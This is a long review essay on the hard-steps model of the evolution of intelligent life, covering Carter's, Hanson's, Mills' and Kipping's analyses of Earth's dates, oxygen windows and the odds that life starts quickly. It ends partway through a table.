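Researchers had already used this mathematics for cancer. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how a cell becomes cancerous after several mutations, each of which would take much longer than a lifetime on average to occur in any given cell. But a human body has about $3 \times 10^{13}$ cells, so about 40% of people develop cancer. Most human cancers require six or seven of these mutations, and a few require only two. Data on the ages at which people develop cancer have confirmed the power law, which researchers sometimes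 use to infer the number of mutations. They can study millions of people, including those who never develop cancer, whereas for intelligence we have only the dates from one planet where it evolved.

Feoli and Rampone also object that Carter ignores how many planets there are. They calculate the average date at which the first civilisation appears anywhere in the universe, and find that the time remaining after it grows with the number of planets. That is correct, but it applies only to the first civilisation, which will be unusually early if there are enough planets. Carter's formula describes a typical civilisation, and we have no reason to think we are the first.

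### Five locks and one hour

The economist Robin Hanson reported in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that the gaps between steps have similar lengths even when the steps differ enormously in difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote his example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in sequence by trying combinations at random. The locks take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, and we hear only about the successes.

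In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual times. The third takes 12 minutes on average, and the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, with about 14 minutes left at the end. Someone who saw only these times could identify the easy locks but could not tell the 10-hour lock from the 100-hour one. If the last lock took a million years on average, successful attempts would be about 90 million times rarer but would look the same.

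For the same reason, the early appearance of life on Earth is weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson and colleagues estimate that life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, within a total window of about 5.4 billion years. If the origin of life was the first of five hard steps, life would appear at least that early on about 32% of successful planets.

### How many steps fit the dates

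The time left after the last step gives an estimate of $n$. If humans arrived at 4.5 billion years in a window of 5.6 billion, the last gap is 1.1 billion years. Setting this equal to the average gap, $5.6/(n+1)$, gives $n \approx 4$. The table shows the probability that a successful planet would finish the steps by 4.5 billion years, for this window and for the 10-billion-year window that Carter first assumed.

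| Hard steps | Arrival by 4.5 billion years, 10-billion-year window | Arrival by 4.5 billion years, 5.6-billion-year window | Average time left, 5.6-billion-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 20% | 65% | 1.9 billion years |
| 4 | 4% | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 5 | 2% | 34% | 0.9 billion years |
| 7 | 0.4% | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 1% | 0.3 billion years |

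(Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's figure for seven steps as 21%, the small difference coming from rounding in the dates.)

The more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of the window success should come. Our arrival would be surprisingly early if there were twenty steps, and slightly late if there were one or two, though not late enough to rule those numbers out. At a 5% threshold, a 5.6-billion-year window is consistent with one to thirteen hard steps. The estimate is imprecise because it uses a single gap, and individual gaps vary widely. With five steps, the average gap is 0.93 billion years and the standard deviation is 0.79 billion.

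Real evolution may differ from the model in ways that change the estimated number of hard steps. Some steps may be followed by a fixed delay, for example while a gas builds up in the atmosphere, which leaves less time for hard steps. A delay of 2 billion years would leave 3.6 billion, of which 2.5 billion had passed when humans arrived. With five hard steps, the chance of humans arriving this early would fall from 34% to 16%, so the dates would favour a smaller number.

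Disasters have the opposite effect. An asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken a particular step, and that step would have to happen again. Intelligence would then evolve mainly on planets where the later steps followed quickly, before the next disaster, so the simple model would underestimate the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom expect this correction to be modest at plausible rates of disaster, because a long interval between disasters also gives hard steps many more chances to occur.

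A single event can also add more than 1 to $n$. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right kind of eye, hand and stomach, where the range of available designs for each part grows steadily with time. The chance of getting all three together grows as the cube of the time, so this single event would add 3 to $n$. An estimate of six could therefore refer to six separate events or to two that each add 3.

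### Why the estimates rose

In 1983 Carter concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as candidates. He had expected several tens of hard steps, because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress towards humans, with changes such as the placenta coming every hundred million years or so.

Carter saw two ways to explain the mismatch. An unforeseen change in climate might make the window much shorter than the Sun's lifetime. Alternatively, and he thought this more likely, many of the evolutionary changes that look like progress might have been unnecessary, and civilisation could just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

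Later climate models supported Carter's first explanation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will kill off land plants or the whole biosphere in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Carter had assumed about 5 billion. On these estimates, humans arrived about 70 to 80% of the way through the window rather than halfway, and a later arrival fits more hard steps. But the arrival is still too early for several tens of hard steps. With 50, the average time left would be about 110 million years, so Carter's second explanation may also be partly right.

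In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, Watson (2008) estimated from the roughly one billion years Earth is expected to remain habitable that there were probably fewer than ten hard steps, with four as his best guess. Hanson and colleagues estimated 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years left and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years before life appeared, and they suggest a middle estimate of at least six. The 12.5 figure is relevant only if the origin of life was itself a hard step, and it could be anywhere between 5.7 and 26 because the date of the first life is uncertain.

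| Estimate | Main basis | Number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carter (1983) | about 5 billion years left | 1 or 2 |
| Carter (2007) | about 1 billion years left, and fossils | 4 to 8, best fit 5 or 6 |
| Watson | about 1 billion years left | below 10, best guess 4 |
| Hanson and colleagues | time left and the date of the first life | at least 6 |
| Lingam and Loeb | candidate events in the history of life | 5 |

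The estimates since 2007 differ by less than the uncertainty in any one of them. They are also not independent, since most use the same models of the ageing Sun.

### Looking for the steps in the fossil record

Several authors have tried to name the steps. In 2007 Carter proposed six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (about 2.5 billion), sexual reproduction (about 1.2 billion), large animals (about 0.6 billion) and humans. He suggested that the first step may have happened on Mars, which would leave five for Earth. The astrophysicists Manasvi Lingam and Abraham Loeb leave out sexual reproduction and count the other five. Mills and colleagues say those five are the most popular candidates in the literature.

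Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between Lingam and Loeb's five steps average 0.84 billion years, and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this even spacing makes the model more plausible, but argue for a different explanation. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that if there were no hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps to be about as long as the time Earth has left.

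The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the model the gaps are equal only on average, and any one set of gaps is usually very uneven. With five steps in 5.6 billion years, the shortest of the six gaps would average 0.16 billion years and the longest 2.3 billion. There is a 10% chance that the four gaps between the steps differ by no more than a factor of three, and a 3% chance that they differ by no more than a factor of two. The proposed steps are therefore more regular than the model predicts. This is probably because authors choose from dozens of major changes, and those who expect even spacing tend to pick evenly spaced events.

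Hanson's comparison with the time left is better evidence, because nobody chose when the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. But it involves only one gap, and a remaining time of 0.3 billion or 2 billion years would have fit the model almost as well.

### The same dates for any degree of difficulty

The dates limit how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. If there were five, each with an average wait of ten windows, the fraction of planets that succeed would be about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. If the average wait were a million windows, the fraction would be about $8 \times 10^{-33}$, but observers would see the same range of dates in both cases.

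Carter's argument is therefore compatible with Hard Intelligence, under which only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ succeeds. Five steps with average waits of about $10^{200}$ windows each would make success that rare. But the dates rule out a version in which the difficulty is spread over many steps. With a thousand hard steps, the chance of arriving as early as we did would be about $10^{-95}$. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up evolution evenly over the last few billion years. If there were a few hard steps, ordinary evolution was enough to get from each one to the next.

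A long series of easy steps fails the same test. Suppose intelligence needed a thousand steps, each with an average wait of only 100 million years. Together they would take 100 billion years on average. Any planet that completed them in time would almost certainly do so just before the end of its window, and the chance that it would have 1.1 billion years to spare would be about $10^{-90}$.

### Steps with only one chance

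A hard step in Carter's sense can fail for a billion years and still succeed later. Hanson and colleagues also consider try-once steps, which succeed or fail immediately and permanently. If such a step has a probability $q$ of success, the chance of completing the whole series becomes

$$P(T) \approx q\,\frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

Since $q$ does not depend on time, it does not change the exponent of $T$ or the timing of the steps on successful planets. If $q$ were one in a trillion, civilisations would be a trillion times rarer, but observers would find the same dates.

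Lacki's example of the genetic code fits this description, since a planet where life gets locked into the wrong code early never gets another chance. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar dead end for brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with life, but only a rare design can develop into a human-level brain. Whichever design comes first fills the ecological niches and keeps better ones from evolving. On the few planets where the right design came first by chance, evolutionary history would look ordinary.

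A try-once step can also have a deadline. Hanson and colleagues suggest that life on Earth may have had only about a billion years to start regulating its own environment before the planet became uninhabitable. If this happened alongside the hard steps, it would affect the dates in almost the same way as a single chance event would.

The dates don't limit how many try-once steps there were. All of the roughly 3,300 coin-flip conditions that would make Hard Intelligence true could be steps of this kind, so intelligence could still be extraordinarily rare even if biologists proved that Earth had passed only one hard step, or none.

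### The last six million years

The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, and everything that distinguishes human minds from those of other living apes has evolved since. If the model could rule out a hard step in this period, it would show that the route from an ape's mind to a human one was easy for evolution, even if earlier steps were hard. Shulman and Bostrom claim only that, with high confidence, at most one hard step occurred in this period. They suggest this may help show where the difficulty in engineering AI lies.

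The narrower claim is right. For two hard steps to fall within the last 6 million years, the gap between them would have to be shorter than that. The chance that a particular gap is shorter than some length $g$ is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

With five hard steps and a window of 5.6 billion years, this is about 0.5% for a gap of 6 million years.

The same figure applies to a single hard step that evolution could not have begun until 6 million years ago, for instance because it required a trait that first appeared in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Completing the step that quickly would have been surprising if it was hard. If it was easy, with an average wait of 6 million years, the chance of success within that time was 63%. The quick success would therefore multiply the odds that the step was easy rather than hard by about 120.

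But a hard step completed within the last 6 million years may have begun earlier. Observers who can study their past appear soon after the last necessary step, so they should expect its completion to be recent, however hard it was. A very short period in which the step was possible would be surprising. Many lineages may have had the chance to take the final step for a long time without doing so. Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of humans and elephants at about 100 million years ago. If the step had been possible since then, the chance of it succeeding this soon would be about 9%. If it had been possible since the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, the chance would be about 41%, so the timing would not be surprising.

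So a hard step could lie between the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and ourselves. Carter put one of his hard steps there, and Mills and colleagues found that every author they surveyed counts the origin of humans as one. These proposals are consistent with the dates if the step had been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened.

Which case applies depends on biology, and we can't determine it from the date of the split, which marks only when our closest surviving relatives branched off. If chimpanzees and bonobos had died out, we would measure from the earlier split with gorillas, although nothing about the evolution of human intelligence would have changed. If our common ancestor with chimpanzees was the first animal able to take the final step, then the step was probably easy. But if other mammals had already been able to take it for 100 million years, the dates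 are consistent with the step being almost arbitrarily hard.

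## The argument that Earth's environment set the pace

Carter rejected short average waits because he could think of no reason why intelligence would have arrived so late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, a team of earth scientists and astronomers, reply in the published version of their paper (*Science Advances*, 2025) that earth scientists can think of many such reasons. They propose that no step on the way to humans was improbable, but that each could happen only once the planet was fit for it, which took billions of years.

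This contradicts Carter's assumption that the processes that set the pace of evolution are unrelated to those that determine how long a planet stays habitable. Carter pictured evolution proceeding by chance on an unchanging planet, whereas Mills and colleagues describe a planet that life keeps changing, with each change in the air or the sea determining what can evolve next. They keep Carter's point about selection effects but apply it differently. In their account, we don't find ourselves on the early Earth for the same reason we don't find ourselves living before rocky planets formed, which is that observers like us weren't yet possible.

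### Windows opened by oxygen

Earth's air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. Oxygen rose permanently above a hundred-thousandth of its present level during the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. It then stayed at perhaps 1 to 10% of the present level for well over a billion years, though some estimates are lower. It settled near its modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far.

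For each candidate hard step, the table shows the conditions it needed alongside the dates. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have nuclei, and oxygenic photosynthesis is photosynthesis that releases oxygen.

| Step | What it needed | When Earth provided it (billion years ago) | Early evidence of the step (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 | 3.7 |
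| Oxygenic photosynthesis | perhaps seas below about 70°C | disputed | 2.9 or earlier |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001 to 0.4% of today's oxygen | 2.4 to 2.2, or earlier | 1.7 to 1.6 |
| Animals | 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen | disputed | about 0.6 |
| Humans | 53 to 59% of today's oxygen | 0.42 to 0.40 | less than 0.001 |

The case is strongest for humans. The oxygen figure comes from the highest places where people live permanently, and it implies that nothing with our need for oxygen could have lived during Earth's first 4.2 billion years, however easily intelligence evolves. Industry that depends on fire needs more oxygen than that, about 88% of today's level. In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), Mills calls the origin of humans "relatively quick" once the air was suitable, because it took hundreds of millions of years rather than billions.

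Eukaryotes fit this argument less well, because their oldest fossils are at least half a billion years younger than the Great Oxidation. The oldest fossils that clearly belong to the group containing all living eukaryotes are about 1.05 billion years old, which would make the delay more than a billion years. The delay may be shorter, because Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, describe microfossils from northern Australia, more than 1.6 billion years old, that the palaeontologist Javaux interprets as members of this group.

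Animals are a harder case. The review of early oxygen that Donoghue and colleagues summarise favours a level of around 10% of today's from the Great Oxidation until shortly before animals appeared. If that is right, there was enough oxygen for simple animals more than a billion years before any existed. Mills and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and mention an experiment that might explain the delay, in which researchers grew clusters of yeast cells at different oxygen levels and selected for size. The clusters became much larger with no oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but at 27% they stayed closer to their original size. Moderately low oxygen might therefore have kept early multicellular life small. The result may not apply to animals, though, because their ancestors probably had whip-like tails that could drive fresh water over the colony, and yeast has none.

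Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, since life began without it and photosynthesis produced it. Life could have started 200 to 800 million years after Earth became habitable. To explain the delay before photosynthesis, Mills and colleagues point to chemical evidence that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, about the limit for today's photosynthetic bacteria. But many climate models put those seas between 0 and 40°C. If those models are right, something else, such as a shortage of land and fresh water, would have to explain the delay.

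Mills and colleagues also list nutrients, salinity, ozone, global glaciations and plate tectonics as conditions that may have held evolution back. Any of these could be right, but a long list makes the theory easier to fit to the facts, because with a dozen conditions changing over time, one will have crossed some threshold shortly before almost any event. A threshold is much better evidence if physiologists have worked it out independently of the date it is meant to explain, as with the oxygen humans need. Mills and colleagues call for this kind of work on every step.

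### Why a step might look unique

The main biological reason to think a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, arose perhaps 40 times, so few people think they are hard to evolve. Biologists call innovations with a single known origin evolutionary singularities, and Mills and colleagues describe three possible explanations for them.

It may really have been improbable, as Carter's model requires.

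Alternatively, the first success may have blocked later ones. Once a lineage has filled a new way of life, latecomers have to compete with specialists. For example, bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, using either chlorophyll or a different pigment called retinal. One system makes better use of the available light and the other gets more energy out of a given amount of protein, so neither can take over completely, but each leaves little room for another system like itself. The count of two may therefore reflect how many ways of life were available more than how hard they were to reach. A success can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably needed air without oxygen to get started, and photosynthesis has since added oxygen to the air.

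Finally, there may have been other origins that left no evidence. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations that seem to have evolved only once are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as expected if evidence is lost over time. He also looked at groups that had each evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between half and three-quarters of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace.

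An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how this could happen. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures called plastids, which descend from bacteria that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second origin.

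However, the example concerns a cell that took over photosynthesis from bacteria that already had it, and nobody has found a second invention of oxygenic photosynthesis. Lost evidence and blocking could make an easy step look unique, but they don't show that any particular step was easy. Suppose $b$ is the probability that an easy step would leave just one visible origin. A hard step would almost certainly leave only one, so seeing only one multiplies the odds that the step was hard by about $1/b$. That is a factor of 2 if $b$ is 0.5 and a factor of 10 if $b$ is 0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of $b$, though Vermeij's results suggest that it is fairly high for ancient innovations. Since people put steps on the list partly because they looked unique, these factors probably overstate the evidence that the steps were hard.

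### How much waiting the dates allow

Watson (2025), one of the main defenders of hard steps, accepts part of the criticism in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* and adds environmental delays to Carter's model. He counts about half a billion years between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and the rise of large animals. With these delays, he finds that two or three hard steps fit Earth's history, whereas the simple model gave three to six.

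His result is easy to reproduce. If the delays add up to $\Delta$, only $T-\Delta$ of the habitable window $T$ is left for the hard steps, and the last of $n$ steps comes on average at

$$\Delta + \frac{n}{n+1}(T-\Delta) = \frac{nT+\Delta}{n+1}.$$

Setting this equal to the date when humans arrived, $t_e$, gives

$$n = \frac{t_e-\Delta}{T-t_e}.$$

The estimate of the number of hard steps divides by the time Earth has left. If that is 1.1 billion years, each 1.1 billion years of delay removes one hard step from the estimate. But *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) supports an earlier finding that life on land could last up to 1.86 billion more years.

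| Total delay (billion years) | Best-fitting hard steps, 1.1 billion years left | Best-fitting hard steps, 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Watson and Mills therefore differ mainly over how long the environment delayed the evolution of intelligence. The dates alone can't settle this, because a long delay with no hard steps and a short delay with three predict the same arrival time. Both are also only best fits to a single gap, so their margins of error are wide.

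Defenders of hard steps can still ask why the human window opened when it did. The independence Carter assumed reappears here, because the chemistry of rocks and the cooling of Earth's interior have no obvious connection with how quickly the Sun brightens. A planet might have taken 500 million years to reach modern oxygen levels, or 50 billion. Earth took 4.2 billion, out of a habitable window of about 5.6 billion.

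This coincidence is real but fairly weak evidence for hard steps. Suppose there were no hard steps and we knew only that the delay was shorter than the window. If every length of delay were equally likely, humans would have a 20% chance of arriving as late as they did. If the probability were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 million years upwards, the chance would be 5%. With four hard steps and no delay, it is 58%. The late arrival therefore favours hard steps by a factor of between 3 and 11, which good geological evidence about what controls oxygen could outweigh.

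Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow to reach modern oxygen levels, and that other planets may get there sooner. That would explain why we appeared close to the end of the window. But if fast planets were common, most observers would live on them and arrive early, and we would be unusual. If most planets are slower than Earth, few of them get enough oxygen in time, and those few tend to get it late. Oxygenation would then behave like a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that such "geologic" hard steps would preserve a version of Carter's model, even if no biological step was hard.

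Hanson grants that every known step might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, since too little is known to rule this out. Besides pointing to the match between the gaps and the time Earth has left, he objects that without hard steps, something else must explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. He argues that it would have to be a very unlikely try-once step, but the published paper suggests that none of those behind us was very unlikely. Either an enormous obstacle would then still be ahead of us, or visible expansion would be impossible. Mills and colleagues mention such possibilities, for instance that something reliably destroys technological species before they can spread between the stars, but don't argue for any of them.

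### Where the oxygen came from

Oxygen got into the air because bacteria evolved a way to split water, so the argument from oxygen partly depends on how likely that innovation was. Watson thinks it is a good candidate for a hard step. It requires two different light-capturing systems working together and a unique catalyst. Only one group of bacteria has it, and every plant and alga acquired it from that group. If it was improbable, most planets with life never get an oxygen-rich atmosphere, and none of the later windows open. Watson is less sure about eukaryotes, because they appeared fairly soon after the Great Oxidation and might have been a near-inevitable result of it.

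Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis existed, oxygenation was only a matter of time. The rise may have taken about 100,000 years, or it may have been delayed for hundreds of millions of years until Earth's interior cooled and its volcanoes and crust changed. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, write that photosynthesis may be as old as 3.5 billion years, which would make the delay over a billion years, and that the reason for its length is unknown. In their model, the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer the delay. This somewhat supports the view that the planet set the pace, since it suggests that the date of oxygenation depended less on when photosynthesis evolved than one might expect. It doesn't show that photosynthesis was likely to evolve at all, and the disputed sea temperatures are weak evidence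 that it was.

### Steps that better air would not help

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the genetic code and symbolic language as hard steps, though neither appears by name on the list Mills and colleagues examined. Carter's original pair of candidates was similar. The preprint argues that both steps are hard because of their structure. A code needs rules that connect symbols with their functions, machinery that applies the rules, and a loop through which the code helps build or maintain that machinery. In a cell, for instance, genes specify the molecules that read genes. None of the three parts is much use alone, so they have to emerge together.

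Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the route to such a system is like the crest of a narrow ridge. A population that stays on the crest reaches the system, but a small deviation to either side sends it down into a stable state where it stops developing. If they are right, life on most inhabited planets would get stuck in such a state, whatever the atmosphere contained.

This argument doesn't depend on the steps having happened only once, so the objections about blocking and lost evidence don't apply to it. Its weakness is that it doesn't estimate how narrow the ridge is. A crude code read by crude machinery might already have been better than nothing, and selection could then have improved both together in small stages. The paper gives a reason why these two steps could have been hard, but it is still a conjecture that they were.

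### What other atmospheres could show

Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model, and they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. Paul Davies, a cosmologist and one of Prokopenko's co-authors, told Nautilus that the case was "far from proven either way". He considers the origin of life the biggest unknown, because nobody understands the process and so nobody can estimate its odds.

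The two sides do make different predictions about rocky planets around other stars, whose atmospheres telescopes are beginning to analyse:

- If the origin of life was a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare.
- If life starts easily but oxygenic photosynthesis was hard, many planets should have air like that of the early Earth and very few should have much oxygen. This is what Watson expects.
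- If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on older planets, and signs of technology should be common on those that are old enough.

Evidence from other planets would be free of the selection effect that applies to Earth's history. Finding oxygen produced by life on several of them would make it very hard to argue that photosynthesis is improbable. It would reveal much less about later steps, because a planet could have had oxygen for two billion years and still have only microbes. Only signs of technology would test the whole sequence.

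### What it would mean for difficulty

If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence is likely to evolve on a living planet that starts out like Earth and stays habitable long enough. But $p$, the fraction of all living planets that produce intelligence, could still be small. Earth's mass, composition and distance from the Sun may have been try-once conditions for building up oxygen, and nobody knows how typical they are. If only one living planet in a million can have enough oxygen, $p$ is at most one in a million, even if intelligent brains evolve easily.

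This kind of rarity differs from Hard Intelligence, where good designs are almost impossible to find. On a planet without oxygen, evolution never gets far enough to test such a design, so the planet doesn't count as a failed search for one. Therefore, if geology alone made intelligence rare, we could estimate how much search it takes without multiplying the number of creatures that have lived on Earth by $1/p$. Even that number might be too high, since environmental conditions held evolution back for much of Earth's history.

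However, the environmental windows don't show that the last step was easy. The air has been fit for humans for about 0.4 billion years, and if it stays that way for another 1.1 billion, we arrived 27% of the way through. Hanson points out that if any hard step remains, Carter's model applies to the time left after the delays. The chance of an arrival as early as ours is 27% with one hard step in this window, 7% with two, and 2% with three. An easy step with an average wait of 0.4 billion years explains our arrival date only about 1.4 times as well as a single step that is almost arbitrarily hard.

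## What Earth's dates and the absence of visible aliens support

Researchers have also used Earth's dates to estimate the chance per billion years that life or intelligence appears on a planet like ours. Here, a step is difficult if its average wait is long compared with the time the planet stays habitable. One analysis concludes that life probably starts quickly and another that we may be alone in the observable universe, although they use nearly the same dates and very similar models.

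### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and many people take this as a sign that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner tested the inference by giving life a constant chance $\lambda$ of starting per billion years. Let $\Delta t_1$ be the time between Earth becoming habitable and the first evidence of life. Let $\Delta t_2$ be the longest that life could have taken to start while still leaving enough time for us to evolve by now. Observers can only find that life began within $\Delta t_2$, so the likelihood of the early date is

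$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}.$$

For very large $\lambda$ this is 1. As $\lambda$ shrinks, it falls to $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$ but no lower. The early date can therefore favour a fast rate over a slow one by a factor of at most $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$. With optimistic dates of 0.2 and 3 billion years, this limit is 15. If intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, life had to start within 0.9 billion years. If the first good evidence of life then comes after 0.8 billion years, the limit is only 1.1.

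The effect of a factor of 15 depends on the prior. The table gives the probability that the average wait for life is longer than a billion years. It uses the optimistic dates and rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, except that the first prior extends down to zero.

| Prior spreads belief evenly over | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the rate $\lambda$ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
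| the powers of ten of $\lambda$ | 50% | 9% |
| the average wait $1/\lambda$ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Spiegel and Turner report a 12% final probability of a long wait for the middle prior, but their formula gives 9%. People who start with the first or third prior are nearly certain, in opposite directions, both before and after seeing the evidence. The evidence shifts the middle prior, but the result depends on the slowest rate that prior allows. If the range extends down to $10^{-22}$ per billion years, which corresponds to roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the final probability of a long wait is 38% instead of 9%.

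Lineweaver and Davis had previously used the same early date to argue that life is probably common. Spiegel and Turner found that this conclusion came almost entirely from a prior that treated every probability of life starting within a billion years as equally likely. For small probabilities, that prior behaves like the one in the first row.

### Two waits in one window

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimates both rates together. Life appears after a wait $t_L$ with rate $\lambda_L$, and intelligence after a further wait $t_I$ with rate $\lambda_I$. Both have to happen within the habitable window $T$, so the joint probability density of the two waits is

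$$P(t_L,t_I)=\frac{\lambda_L\lambda_I\,e^{-\lambda_L t_L-\lambda_I t_I}}{1-\dfrac{\lambda_L e^{-\lambda_I T}-\lambda_I e^{-\lambda_L T}}{\lambda_L-\lambda_I}}, \qquad t_L+t_I<T.$$

The numerator is the ordinary density for two consecutive random waits. The denominator is the chance that both finish in time, which accounts for the selection effect. Life began at an unknown date before the earliest evidence of it, so Kipping integrates this density over all the dates the evidence allows.

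He starts the window 4.404 billion years ago, when zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water, and ends it 0.9 billion years from now, which makes $T$ about 5.3 billion years. Undisputed microfossils show that life existed within 0.939 billion years of the start. Carbon trapped in older zircons may show that life existed within 0.304 billion years, but the carbon's origin is disputed.

Kipping's main result follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the time from the start of the window to the first evidence of life, and $t_e$ the time until humans arrived. If life and intelligence are both very slow, all the timetables that fit in the window are about equally likely. The density for observers arriving at $t_e$ is then $2t_e/T^2$, and the chance that life had appeared by $x$ is $x/t_e$, which multiply to $2x/T^2$. If life starts almost immediately and only intelligence is slow, life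 has certainly appeared by $x$, and the density for arriving at $t_e$ is $1/T$. Dividing the second result by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{fast life}}{\text{slow life}}=\frac{T}{2x}.$$

This ratio is 2.8 for the microfossils and 8.7 for the disputed carbon. Assuming that intelligence evolves faster only raises it, so Kipping presents these figures as minimum odds that hold however fast intelligence evolves and whatever the prior for the two rates. But they are ratios of likelihoods, so someone who began by thinking slow life a hundred times as probable as fast life would still favour slow life after either update.

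Some of his other results do require a prior. Kipping rejects the spread over powers of ten because someone has to choose its limits. He instead considers the fraction $f$ of reruns of Earth's history in which the event would happen within the window, and uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that follows from a general rule:

$$\text{prior}(f)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{f(1-f)}}.$$

This prior needs no limits, treats success and failure symmetrically, and puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. He reasons that an event probably happens on nearly all such planets or on very few, since a fraction near one half would require a coincidence. With this prior, the odds for fast life become 3.1 and 9.5.

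### What 3:2 odds mean

Kipping also reports odds of 3:2 that intelligence would rarely re-emerge if Earth's history ran again. In his model, intelligence cannot evolve quickly, because it took around 4 billion years to appear after life did. He therefore compares the hypothesis that it evolves extremely slowly with the average over every possible rate, weighted by the prior. The ratio lies between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on the prior and the date of the first life. The model assumes that evolution could have produced intelligence at any time, which Mills and colleagues dispute.

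The average in this ratio includes fast rates that our late arrival rules out. Removing them makes all the remaining rates more probable, including moderate ones, so the ratio does not compare rare intelligence with common intelligence. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that intelligence would arise in fewer than one rerun in a hundred rises from about 6% to about 10%. Under a prior spread evenly over thirty powers of ten, the ratio would be almost exactly 1, because nearly all the rates in that prior are already slow.

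Even taken at face value, a ratio of 3:2 is very weak evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four. A single toss of heads favours the second possibility by 3:2, but few people would draw any conclusion from it.

### An earlier common ancestor

The evidence that life began quickly has since become stronger. In 2024 Moody and colleagues estimated that the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They compared genes that duplicated before that ancestor lived, and calibrated the rate of change with fossils and chemical traces. Life must have begun even earlier. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, puts the 4.2-billion-year date into his formula and gets odds of 13:1 in favor of a quick start, above the conventional threshold of 10:1 for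 strong evidence.

Kipping finds that the odds stay above 11:1 for any remaining lifetime of the biosphere, and at about 10:1 or higher even if some unknown civilisation had already arisen half a billion years ago. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, they could be as low as 9:1. The odds depend more on the date of the common ancestor. Its 95% range is 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, which corresponds to odds between 8:1 and 36:1. Kipping warns that this dating is recent and may not survive further scrutiny.

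There is a more basic reason to doubt that these are minimum odds. Kipping treats everything between the first life and human intelligence as one random event. If it took $k$ hard steps instead, life had to start even earlier to leave time for them, so an early start is less surprising when life is slow. The same calculation then gives

$$\frac{\text{fast life}}{\text{slow life}}=\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{T/t_e}{1-(1-x/t_e)^k},$$

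which reduces to Kipping's formula when $k=1$. The popular list of five hard steps has four after the origin of life.

| First evidence of life | Billion years ago | Odds for fast life, one later step | Odds for fast life, four later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
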